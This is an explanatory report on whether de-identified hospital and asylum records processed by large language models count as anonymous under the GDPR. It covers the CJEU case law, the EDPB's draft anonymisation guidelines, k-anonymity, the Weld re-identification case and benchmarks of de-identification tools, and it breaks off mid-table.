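# Privacy risks of processing anonymised medical records and refugee data with large language models under the GDPR

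## The records, the pipeline and the basic terms

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, using patterns from a very large body of writing. Hospitals and asylum authorities now use them to process files about individuals. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers such a file if it is personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. The regulation does not apply to anonymous data, which relates to no such person, so organisations have a good reason to remove names before an LLM processes a file. But removing names does not always make a file legally anonymous, because the person it describes may still be identifiable.

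### The records and their uses

A hospital record contains tables of laboratory values, medicines and diagnosis codes. It also contains prose, namely the notes doctors and nurses write at each visit, radiology and pathology reports, and the letter sent to the patient's own doctor after discharge.

Refugee files tend to contain a higher proportion of free text than medical records. The main part of an asylum claim is an interview in which the applicant tells an official who they are and why they fled. British transcripts of these interviews can run to 50 pages or more, according to *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), published by the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Aid workers keep casework notes on family, housing, money and threats. Clinics in camps and reception centres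 keep health records of screening results, vaccinations, chronic illnesses and injuries. One refugee may appear in all of these files and in a hospital's, with the same journey and scars described in each. Much of this information is special category data, which Article 9 GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. This category includes data on health, ethnic origin, religion and political opinion.

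Staff at Duke Health, an American hospital group to which the GDPR does not apply, use an LLM tool called Scout to ask questions about one patient's record at a time. Scout links each claim in its answer to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what staff ask for, based on 80,465 requests from 2,635 users, covering 37,002 patient records. Staff wanted a summary in 40.4% of requests, looked up particular facts in 15.9%, drafted or reworded a document in 15.7%, asked for an evaluation in 14.7% and extracted structured data in 10.9%. Research and registries accounted for only 2.1% of requests, though about a third of those were for structured extraction, which turns notes into the rows of a table.

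European hospitals want to use LLMs in similar ways. At University Hospital Bonn, Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026), in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, gave 22 radiologists ten ready-made prompts for a week. The radiologists liked the tool best for translating and correcting reports. They also saw promise in using it to assign each diagnosis its code from the international ICD-10 list, but this saved them little time because they had to check the codes. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) covers locally run models that answer clinical questions from a patient's history. The university hospital in Hamburg has an LLM draft the doctor's letter at the end of a stay, according to *UKE*, a Heise online news report on the launch. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a system at the Mayo Clinic in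 the United States that sends radiation oncologists a daily email with summaries of their patients and a list of clinical trials that might suit the new patients.

On the asylum side, the best-documented user is the Home Office, which runs two tools. One summarises interview transcripts and cut reviewing time by 23 minutes per case in a pilot. The other answers caseworkers' questions from the ministry's notes on countries of origin and saved 37 minutes. According to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, the question-answering tool went on general release in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* says the ministry now uses both in every asylum decision. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, identify the underlying model as GPT-4o, a commercial model from the American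 company OpenAI. Germany may follow with its own tools. A government bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), would write automated monitoring of asylum procedures into the Asylum Act.

Scout works inside the patient's identified chart. Bonn also processes records with the names in, and to compensate it runs an openly available model on a single server in its own data centre, with no internet connection. *A Transformer-Based Pipeline for German Clinical Document De-Identification* starts from the premise that data protection rules out using ChatGPT and similar models on real patient data, and that removing identifiers by hand is tedious and slow. A hospital that would rather use a commercial model would therefore need automatic removal to make it usable.

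### Five steps and five copies

A full pipeline has five steps, though many organisations run only some of them. Each step leaves a copy of the patient's information.

| Step | What happens | Copy left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Remove identifiers | Software or a clerk deletes or replaces names, numbers and dates | Text |
| Embed | A model turns each passage into a list of numbers | Vectors |
| Retrieve | Software finds the stored passages closest to a question | Logs |
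| Generate | An LLM writes an answer from those passages | Answers |
| Train (sometimes) | A developer adjusts a model on the records | Weights |

The cleaned text usually sits beside the original, because the hospital still needs the original to treat the patient.

To embed the text, software splits it into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. This list is called an embedding, or vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a sentence about high blood sugar has a vector close to that of a sentence about diabetes, even though the two share few words. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors *q* and *d* is the cosine of the angle between them, *q·d* / (|*q*| |*d*|). It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. A vector store is a database of these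 vectors, and it usually holds the passages too.

When a doctor types a question, the software embeds it in the same way, fetches the passages with the highest scores and pastes them into the prompt, the text that the LLM receives. The LLM then writes its answer from these passages. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (Guan, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 articles on it. Many of the systems in those articles search guidelines and textbooks, which contain no patient records, while others search patient records directly. Either kind of system can process personal data, because a question can contain it even when the documents do not. For example, a caseworker who asks the Home Office's policy tool about converts from a certain town may well be describing the applicant, and if the system logs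 questions, it will store that description.

Logs can also contain patient data. At Duke, every request is logged as an event that links one user, one patient record, one response and its citations, and the hospital group sends the prompts and responses to an index for protected health information. Yeh and colleagues then used another LLM to classify the 46,485 distinct logged prompts. They also de-identified the example prompts they published, which suggests that staff had typed patients' details into some of them. In Bonn, the data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days. Nowak and colleagues warn that chat histories, prompts and server logs all need their own access controls and retention rules.

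People tend to put a model's answers into letters, charts or case files, and those answers can be wrong. In the Home Office pilot, specialists withdrew 9% of the interview summaries because they were inaccurate or had gaps. An inaccurate summary that nobody catches adds a false statement about a person to their file.

Training is the rarest step and the hardest to undo. Each batch of training text slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, of which a large model has billions. IDM, a subsidiary of the university hospital in Hamburg, says it trained its tool ARGO on the hospital's clinical documentation. In *IDM on Heise*, a post on the company's site, Weiss describes training on 7 million de-identified patient records. The hospital group Schön Klinik has also used ARGO since August 2026, so doctors there work with a tool trained on notes about Hamburg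 patients, and deleting the original notes would not change it.

### Identifiers, and the words for removing them

*Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), defines identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. The EDPB is the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities. A **direct identifier**, such as a name or patient number, identifies a person by itself. A **quasi-identifier**, which might be an age, district or diagnosis, does so only in combination with other details. In the Board's example, a street is full of people in black suits and people with dogs, but only one person in a suit is walking a dog, so the two details together identify that person although neither does alone.

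**De-identification** means removing or replacing identifiers in a record. This technical step may or may not make the data legally anonymous. Because the word often misleads people, the EDPB tells controllers (the organisations that decide why and how to process data) not to describe data as "de-identified" if the individuals are still identifiable.

**Pseudonymisation** is a narrower term. It means transforming personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect (the GDPR's definition, as paraphrased by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2025). For example, a hospital pseudonymises its records if it replaces each name with a code and locks the list of codes in another system, though it can still reverse the replacement. ECRIN's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation*, a European clinical research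 network's summary of the Board's earlier guidance, lists the common methods (replacing direct identifiers, treating quasi-identifiers, using cryptography or lookup tables) and adds that pseudonymisation does not make data anonymous.

The Board uses **anonymisation** to mean any processing that succeeds in producing anonymous data. No particular technique guarantees this result. **Re-identification** means working out whom a de-identified record is about.

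### The governor's hospital record

The classic example of re-identification dates from the 1990s. The Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts, which bought health insurance for state employees, held data on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred details for each medical encounter. It gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry because it believed the data were anonymous. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars. Both files contained ZIP code, birth date and sex, and the voter list also contained names. The governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the voter list had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his ZIP code. This method, called linkage, matches two datasets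 on the details they share, so that the names in one can be attached to the diagnoses in the other.

Sweeney also estimated from the 1990 census that the combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth was likely to be unique for 87% of the American population. This figure and the governor's case became famous as proof that anyone could identify anyone else from such details.

The epidemiologist Barth-Jones (2012) re-examined the case in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*. The voter list had 54,805 names, about 55% of the city's residents, so being the only match on the list did not prove that Weld was the only match in the city. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged fifty in his ZIP code, and the chance that none of the other 173 shared his birthday is (364/365)^173, or about 62%. That seems too low, because the list had already ruled out the men who were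 registered. If 35% of the men were missing from it, as Barth-Jones estimates for the city's adults, the chance rises to roughly 85%. He also cites a later estimate by Philippe Golle that puts the unique share of the national population at about 63%.

His other objection is that the voter list was unnecessary, because anyone who had followed the news could have found Weld's record. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996. Television stations replayed the footage, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and his discharge the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. This weakens the claim that a twenty-dollar voter list would have exposed any patient in Massachusetts. But it does little to reassure people whose stories others know, since someone who knows when they fell ill, where they went and what happened to them there may be able to find their records without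 a register.

### Hiding in a group: k-anonymity

Sweeney's remedy was to make linkage ambiguous. A table is **k-anonymous** if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least *k* rows, so that a match on those details alone leads to a group of at least *k* people. The data holder achieves this by coarsening values (a year in place of a full birth date) or suppressing them. These four rows, from a longer example of Sweeney's, satisfy the rule for *k* = 2. The quasi-identifiers are race, year of birth, sex and ZIP code, and the asterisk replaces the last digit of the ZIP code.

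| Race | Born | Sex | ZIP code | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | m | 0214* | Short breath |
| Black | 1965 | m | 0214* | Chest pain |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213* | Hypertension |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213* | Hypertension |

Suppose a neighbour knows that a certain Black man, born in 1965 and living in the first area, is in the table. The neighbour can narrow him down to two rows but no further. But both women have hypertension, so anyone who knows that one of them is in the table learns her diagnosis without finding out which row is hers. The rule protects the link between a person and a row, so it doesn't protect a diagnosis that all the matching rows share.

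It also rests on Sweeney's stated assumption that the holder can tell which details might also appear in an outside source. If the holder misjudges this, the data are less anonymous than they look. A table can be checked column by column, but a doctor's note has no columns, and any sentence in it might contain a detail that somebody else already knows.

### An invented record

The following note and the patient it describes are fictional. A hospital in Germany has removed her name, date of birth, address, patient number and the date of the visit, and is about to run the rest through the pipeline.

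> This example record is invented. The patient is a woman in her thirties from Eritrea who lives in a rural district in Germany. She attended with a Tigrinya interpreter. Her type 2 diabetes is poorly controlled. She has a healed fracture of the left forearm and scars on her back, and she reports beatings in detention in Libya. The plan is to adjust her medication, refer her to physiotherapy and review her in three months.

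## When data counts as anonymous under the GDPR

Removing the invented patient's name takes her note outside the GDPR only if she can no longer be identified. The regulation has a test for this, but its wording does not settle who must be unable to identify her. European judges have considered that question since 2016.

### The legal definition

Under Article 4(1) GDPR, data is personal if it relates to someone who can be identified directly or indirectly, whether through a name, an identification number or location data, or through factors specific to their physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. A country of origin, a chronic illness and a scar could therefore be enough, in combination, to identify someone.

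Article 4(5) defines pseudonymisation but does not settle whether pseudonymised data is personal data for a recipient without access to the list of codes.

The test for whether a person is identifiable is in Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles. It covers all the means, including singling out, reasonably likely to be used "either by the controller or by another person" to identify someone. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors, such as the cost of identification, the time it takes and the available technology.

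Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, distinguishes two readings of the words "another person". On the absolutist reading, data is personal for everybody if anyone can identify the person. On the relative reading, whether data is personal depends on who holds it. A hospital almost always keeps its original charts, so on the absolutist reading its coded notes would remain personal data whoever held them.

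### The case law from Breyer to SRB

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, developed its approach to when data counts as anonymous in cases that did not involve medical records or LLMs.

In *Breyer* (2016), German federal government websites stored each visitor's IP address, a number that an internet provider assigns to a connection. The government could not identify visitors from this number, but the provider could. The Court held that the address could still be personal data for the government, because the government had legal means of obtaining the provider's information. Data can therefore be personal even if no single party holds all the information needed to identify someone. However, a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant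 in practice.

*Scania* (2023) concerned data that one organisation passes to another. A vehicle identification number describes a vehicle, and manufacturers such as Scania must make these numbers available to independent businesses in the repair and parts trade. If such a business can reasonably connect a number to the vehicle's owner, the number is personal data for that business. The Court held that it is then indirectly personal data for the manufacturer too, because the manufacturer made it available.

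In *OC v Commission* (2024), the EU's anti-fraud office had published a press release accusing an unnamed scientist of fraud. The Court examined whether readers could reasonably identify the scientist by combining the release with information on the internet. Because the office had written the release for journalists, these readers included investigative journalists, who are better at research than most people. On the absolutist reading, the information would have counted as personal data simply because the office knew the scientist's name.

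The CJEU case closest to a pipeline for patient records is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), or *SRB*, which involved free text, a code and an outside firm. After the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, arranged the sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, it invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people. The Board gave each comment a random 33-digit code, kept the commenters' identities in a separate database and passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the Board could connect a code to a commenter. The Board had not mentioned Deloitte in its privacy statement, and some commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees EU bodies.

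The EDPS argued that pseudonymised data is always personal data because the information linking it to a person exists somewhere. The CJEU rejected this. Pseudonymisation can, depending on the circumstances, prevent everyone except the controller from identifying the people who wrote the comments, in which case the comments are not personal data for anyone else. For this to apply to Deloitte, it would have to be unable either to undo the protective measures or to identify the writers in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. It also did not set standards for the measures themselves, which Chiara thinks will disappoint anyone who hoped for them.

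The comments were still personal data for the agency, which held the commenters' identities, and that was enough to require it to tell them about Deloitte. The CJEU judged this duty from the collector's perspective, regardless of whether the recipient could later identify anyone, because an organisation must name the likely recipients when it collects the data. The same applies to a hospital that collects data from its patients and plans to send their notes to a research institute or an LLM company.

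The Court also held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it. It relied on an earlier case in which an examiner's comments on an exam paper were information about the examiner as well as the candidate. A doctor's assessment in a patient's note may likewise be information about the doctor, so removing only the patient's details might not make the note anonymous.

*SRB* arose under a separate regulation for EU bodies, but Chiara notes that the regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR and that the Court interprets the two definitions alike. The same file of coded notes can therefore be personal data for the hospital that made it and anonymous for someone else.

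### Whose perspective counts

The EDPB turned these judgments into a procedure in its draft guidelines of July 2026, which update a 2014 opinion on anonymisation. An organisation that judged a dataset anonymous under that opinion does not have to repeat the assessment, although the EDPB considers periodic checks good practice.

The assessor first asks for whom the data is meant to be anonymous. If a hospital has replaced the names in its notes with codes and kept the originals, whether the notes are anonymous depends on who holds them.

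| Holder of the coded notes | Whose perspective counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The hospital's | Personal |
| A company running an LLM on the hospital's instructions | The hospital's | Personal |
| An independent research institute | The institute's | Anonymous if the institute has no realistic way to identify patients |
| An institute likely to pass the notes to someone who may be able to identify patients | The institute's and the next recipient's | Personal for both |
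| Anyone, after publication | All likely readers' | Anonymous only if none of them has a realistic way to identify patients |

According to the EDPB, data is personal for a processor if the controller can identify the people in it, because a controller could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing the work. If a hospital can identify its patients, a company that runs a hosted LLM on the hospital's behalf is handling personal data, even if nobody at the company could recognise a patient. The company then has a processor's legal obligations.

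The Board bases this rule on the purpose of the GDPR and cites no judgment for it. In *SRB*, the EDPS had pointed out that Deloitte was not the controller and was under contract to the agency, but the CJEU saw no need to examine the argument. A company could still try to persuade a court that coded notes are not personal data when it holds them, but a hospital that relied on that argument succeeding would be taking a considerable risk.

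The EDPB contrasts the processor with an independent institute that receives excerpts from a hospital's patient records for research. The excerpts do not identify anyone by themselves, they will never go back to the hospital, and the institute decides what to do with them. In that case, whether the excerpts are personal data is judged from the institute's perspective. The hospital still has to treat its own copy as personal data. An LLM company that trained its own products on a hospital's notes would also be choosing its own purpose, so the hospital could not assume that the processor rule covered that use.

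### What someone could realistically do

Once the perspective is clear, the assessor considers how the holder might identify somebody, alone or with help. A technique counts even if a business partner lacks the skill to use it, as long as the partner could easily hire a specialist.

The EDPB also lists others who may get hold of the data: rogue employees, neighbours, relatives, investigative journalists, domestic and foreign intelligence agencies, unethical companies and cybercriminals. An assessor need not consider all of them every time. The EDPB cautions against arguing that nobody would have a motive to identify people, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify others by accident.

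Legal prohibitions reduce the risk of re-identification more than contracts do. An assessor can generally assume that people will obey a law against re-identification unless there is evidence to the contrary, for example that nobody enforces the law, that people would gain from breaking it, or that people have broken it before in comparable situations. The Board also notes that the laws restraining domestic agencies may not restrain foreign ones, which matters for refugees.

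An LLM provider's contractual promise not to re-identify patients carries less weight than a statutory ban. The EDPB does not treat such a promise as a legal prohibition, because the parties can revise or ignore it, and it can only complement technical measures. Health research does have a statutory ban, in Article 61(3) of Regulation 2025/327, the law on the European Health Data Space. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working table of proposed GDPR amendments, reproduces a draft recital that cites health data users' obligations under that article as an example.

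Whether data is anonymous also depends on how much time and money re-identification would take, and AI is reducing both. According to the EDPB, most documented re-identification techniques already run in reasonable time on ordinary computers, particularly against records of individuals. The effort is often in finding the extra information needed for a match. AI agents, which are programs that use an LLM to carry out tasks in many steps, can search public sources for some of it, and the EDPB expects them to reduce the time and cost further. A note might therefore become personal data without any change to its text. If matching it would have taken an investigator weeks but software can now do it in an afternoon, an old assessment of anonymity may no longer hold. The holder would then be accountable under the GDPR for any further processing.

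### No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference

The guidelines contain three criteria for testing the data. If it passes all of them, the organisation can safely treat it as anonymous.

No Record Isolation requires that the data contain no unique combination of details relating to one individual. A record means everything in the data that is known to relate to the same person, even if it covers several rows or documents. Longer records are more likely to be unique. Even Sweeney's four-row table would fail, since each of the two men has a diagnosis that no other row shares. A collection of doctors' notes is even less likely to pass, because hardly any two notes contain the same details.

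The No Linkage criterion concerns whether data can be matched with other data about the same person. The EDPB thinks data is likely to pass if the information is not recorded elsewhere and does not correlate with similar information from other contexts. Answers to an opinion poll might pass if they include no demographic details. Measurements of a bodily state that varies over time might also pass if many patients have similar values. Data about a refugee's journey is much less likely to pass because several organisations may have the journey on file.

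No Inference is the most complicated criterion. Data fails it if someone can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful. A specific conclusion concerns a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data under assessment, and not be obtainable from general knowledge or information about the population at large.

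Adding up or averaging the data does not always prevent such conclusions. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that it pays its engineers €550,000 a year in total. An internal report adds that there are six engineers, and that five of them form a team costing €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. Inferring that someone is in a dataset at all can also be harmful. The EDPB's example is a rowing club, but a list of patients at a clinic for torture survivors would reveal far more.

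### The test with and without the person's record

It can be hard to tell whether a conclusion about a person comes from that person's record or from what is true of people like them. Ideally the assessor traces how somebody would reach the conclusion. If the software is too opaque for that, the EDPB suggests running the same anonymisation process on the dataset with and without the person's record, and checking whether the conclusion follows from both results.

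In symbols, let *D* be the original dataset, *D′* the same dataset without John Smith's record, *A* the anonymisation process and *B* any background information. Someone wants to know whether John Smith has a property *S*, such as diabetes. If

*P*(*S* | *A*(*D*), *B*) ≈ *P*(*S* | *A*(*D′*), *B*),

the conclusion does not depend on his record. It rests on information about the wider population, and the data passes the criterion as far as this conclusion is concerned. If the two probabilities differ significantly, the data reveals something about him in particular.

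Suppose a hospital publishes a table showing that 12 of its 40 patients from Eritrea have diabetes, and one of the 12 is a woman whose neighbour knows where she is from. Using the table, the neighbour might estimate her chance of having diabetes at 30%. Without her record, the table would show 11 of 39, or about 28%, so her record barely changes what the neighbour learns about her. Now suppose the table breaks the figures down by district and shows only one Eritrean patient in hers, who has diabetes. That row would not exist without her record, and if the neighbour knows that she attended the hospital, it reveals her diagnosis.

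The test resembles differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much one person's record can change a published result. For an LLM trained on patient records, it would mean training a second model without the patient's record, asking both models the same questions and comparing their answers, which would take a lot of computing for one patient. The guidelines cover AI models only briefly and refer to the Board's earlier Opinion 28/2024 on them.

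If the organisation has deleted the original dataset and cannot make the comparison, the EDPB lets it show that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge or population data. This protects ordinary research findings. For example, a bank may learn from old loans that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. It can apply this finding to a new customer and the old data may still be anonymous, but what it infers about that customer is personal data.

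To be effective, an attack must be accurate enough, and the attacker confident enough, to distinguish a person and treat them differently. Perfect accuracy is not required, and success against one individual is sufficient. But the Board does not regard a technique as effective if it gets only one employee's salary right and the attacker cannot tell which one. Because LLMs can produce many plausible guesses about who a patient might be, it is important to measure how often a confident guess is correct as well as how many patients the model identifies.

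### When the data fails a criterion

Data that fails a criterion is not automatically personal. If a record is unique, the assessor must still check whether someone could single out the person behind it, perhaps using other data. If the data can be linked to another dataset, the assessor applies all three criteria again to the combination. For example, a table might list sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, with several people sharing each combination. Linking it to a second table with the same columns identifies nobody, but if the second table also contains names or other details that single people out, the first table is personal data. It is harder to argue that data is anonymous when it allows a specific and meaningful inference, because that inference already amounts to personal data about an identifiable person.

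An organisation can carry out the assessment in two ways. Under the simplified approach, it ignores differences in what various holders know and can do, and treats the data as personal if someone with the right extra information could identify the people in it. This can go beyond what the law requires, and the EDPB stresses that the approach is not an alternative legal standard. A complainant cannot use it to prove that an organisation broke the GDPR.

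The contextual approach follows the legal test more closely. The organisation works out who could get the data and what each of them could do with it, but it may overlook someone's abilities and wrongly declare the data anonymous. The organisation can start with the simplified approach and switch if it finds a possible way to identify someone.

The EDPB gives the example of a research institute that has deleted its original data but holds a table of patients' diagnoses with their sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Anyone who knows these details about a patient, and knows that the patient is in the table, can link the patient to their record. The institute accepts that hackers, authorities or accidental recipients might obtain the table. Friends and relatives are most likely to know who is in it, but the institute considers it extremely unlikely that a leaked copy would reach them.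 Its own researchers never met the patients. It concludes that nobody who might realistically get the table would know that a given person was included. A hospital could not simply apply this reasoning to its own research database, because its staff know whom they have treated.

Whichever approach the organisation takes, the data must be anonymous for every person in it. If one patient in 10,000 is identifiable, the whole dataset is personal data unless the organisation handles that patient's data separately. This rule may be among the hardest to satisfy, because large collections of medical records are likely to include a few patients with very rare diseases or well-known stories.

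Anonymising personal data is itself a form of processing. A hospital that uses an LLM to remove names therefore needs a legal basis and, for health data, an exemption under Article 9(2).

### Loophole or excessive burden

The EDPB has had reservations about judging data from the recipient's perspective. In *SRB* it supported the EDPS and, according to the CJEU's judgment, argued that a controller could improperly take data out of EU law by sending it to an outside organisation, which could then share it, publish it or transfer it to other countries without restriction, even if the people concerned faced significant risks. The Court answered that a later transfer can make the data personal again. If one cannot rule out that the next recipient has reasonable means of identifying people, the GDPR covers both the transfer and what that recipient then does with the data.

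*Context Is Not a Loophole*, an article in the newsletter digidata, reports that the Austrian privacy group noyb saw "very little room" for exempting pseudonymised data and regarded *SRB* as a ruling on particular facts. The article strongly disagrees, arguing that the processor rule already stops companies from evading the GDPR by passing data through contractors, and that recipients who cannot identify anyone should not have to act as if they could.

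The processor rule works well for contractors, but it does not help with independent recipients. Coded notes are not personal data for such a recipient, who may therefore hold thousands of them for years without any GDPR duty to keep them secure. If identification later becomes easier, the duties will apply, but the notes may already have leaked. The EDPB recommends safety margins and regular reassessment to limit this risk, but their effect largely depends on whether recipients follow the advice.

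Other critics worry about the burden on organisations. Although digidata welcomes the Board's acceptance that context matters, it calls the guidelines "possibly overcautious" and complains that they leave too much practical uncertainty. It fears that organisations that can never be sure their data is anonymous will give up on anonymisation and keep working with richer, fully identifiable records. This seems plausible for a small hospital asked to estimate what foreign intelligence agencies can do. But an assessment that left out those agencies could badly underestimate the risk to a refugee.

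### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would have added the relative approach to Article 4(1), so that information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not realistically identify the person, even if someone else could. The information also would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The Commission also wanted the power to specify, through secondary legislation, when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

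The sentence on later recipients was the most contentious part of the definition. In *Scania* and *SRB*, the Court had held that data made available to someone who can identify the person is personal for both the provider and the recipient. Even digidata, which defends the relative approach, found the sentence on later recipients harder to support than the rest of the definition.

EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers in February to reject the new definition, arguing that it did not match the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the two bodies also argued in their Joint Opinion 2/2026 that a definition should state what personal data is "instead of what it is not", and that the Commission should not decide by secondary legislation how far data protection law reaches.

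The member states' governments moved the same way in the Council of the EU. Their compromise text of 20 February 2026 dropped both the new definition and the Commission's new power. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven member states, objected that the change would undermine some of the package's most important simplifications. In June, *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), from the policy think tank CIPL, again called for a relative definition in Article 4(1), so that organisations could focus their resources on the risks that matter most to individuals.

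The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. The EDPB is to provide technical and legal guidance so that organisations apply these techniques consistently. Rudl writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the definition stays the same only on the surface and that the new pseudonymisation rules are meant to make AI training easier. The position also covers companies' use of personal data for AI training on the basis of legitimate interest. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, though the German objections Rudl describes mainly concern cookies.

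The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Tar's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a draft report from its civil liberties committee that would delete several of the Commission's proposals for relaxing the GDPR. Members debated a first draft on 13 July and have since tabled many amendments. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, after which it can begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission. Meanwhile, the existing definition applies. The EDPB's guidelines are not final either, because the Board adopted the July text (version 1.0) for public consultation.

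## Removing identifiers from free text

A hospital must remove names, dates and identifying numbers from its notes before it can argue that the notes are anonymous. Deleting a column can be enough in a table, but in free text, software has to find each identifier among thousands of ordinary words, and it misses some.

### How the tools work

The oldest tools use pattern rules to find strings shaped like dates, phone numbers or email addresses, and word lists to find common names and towns. These tools are fast and predictable, but they miss misspelt names and unfamiliar phone formats.

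A trained entity recogniser is a small language model trained on notes in which people have marked the identifiers. It labels words as names, places and so on from the surrounding words, so it can often tell May the month from May the surname. It may do badly on notes unlike its training notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) cites a recogniser that found only 39% of the names in a set of American nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%.

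A prompted LLM does not need notes in which identifiers are already marked. The user describes in plain language what to remove, perhaps with a few examples. Some developers have the LLM rewrite the whole note with placeholders such as [NAME], but it may also change other text. Burkin's toolkit, DeidSharp, has the LLM list only the identifiers. Ordinary software then searches the note for each listed item and ignores any that do not occur there.

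Burkin ran each method on intensive-care nursing notes containing 844 realistic but fake identifiers. Recall is the share of identifiers that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its removals that were identifiers.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Trained recogniser | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| LLM on a local computer | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Recogniser and LLM, removing whatever either finds | 98.7% | 57.1% |

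The recogniser mainly added place names, finding 19 of the 23 the LLM had missed. Having the LLM check its own findings was a mistake, because it rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers.

Once a tool has found an identifier, it can leave a placeholder or insert a realistic surrogate, such as a fictional name. Surrogates make missed identifiers harder to spot, though they do not reduce their number. If the tool missed a patient's home town, a reader could not easily tell the real town from the fake ones around it. The Greek tool Morpheus, which Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues tested on discharge summaries (*Morpheus*, 2026), also shifts all the dates in a document by the same random interval, so the time between an operation and a discharge stays correct.

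### Why recall comes first

If *TP* is the number of identifiers a tool removes, *FN* the number it misses and *FP* the number of other items it removes by mistake, then

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*) and precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*).

A missed identifier can expose a patient and make the whole dataset personal data, and the hospital cannot undo the disclosure once it has shared the note. Removing text unnecessarily loses information, but the hospital still has the original.

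Recall alone is a poor measure because a tool that deleted the entire note would score 100%. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 gives missed identifiers and needless deletions equal weight, so the tool with the highest F1 may still miss more identifiers than a lower-scoring one.

### A test on children's cancer notes

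*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared eight LLMs with older tools on 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in 97 of the notes, and the other three contained none. The first prompt listed the 18 kinds of identifier in HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, had the best F1, with 96.0% recall and 88.3% precision. TiDE, a purpose-built tool from Stanford, reached 75.9% recall, and OpenMed PII, a trained recogniser, reached 80.1%. Another LLM, DeepSeek V3.2, had a higher recall than Sonnet, at 98.3%, but made 2,264 unnecessary removals, compared with Sonnet's 679.

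The comparison is somewhat unfair to TiDE, which normally receives a list of each patient's real identifiers but had none here, though the list may not have helped much. On 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, TiDE had about 97% recall with or without the list, the highest of any system. Those notes contained mostly standard identifiers, so local shorthand in the cancer notes probably explains much of the LLMs' large lead there.

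Even Sonnet often missed that shorthand. Of its 211 misses, 61 were local identifiers: 38 abbreviations of institutions, such as "TCH" for the hospital itself, 15 names of buildings or facilities, and 8 department or clinic codes. An outsider might take "TCH" for a medical term. Palacios and colleagues therefore wrote a second prompt that named such identifiers, and a third that also listed things to leave alone, such as drug doses and laboratory values. These are Sonnet's averages over five runs:

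| Prompt | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
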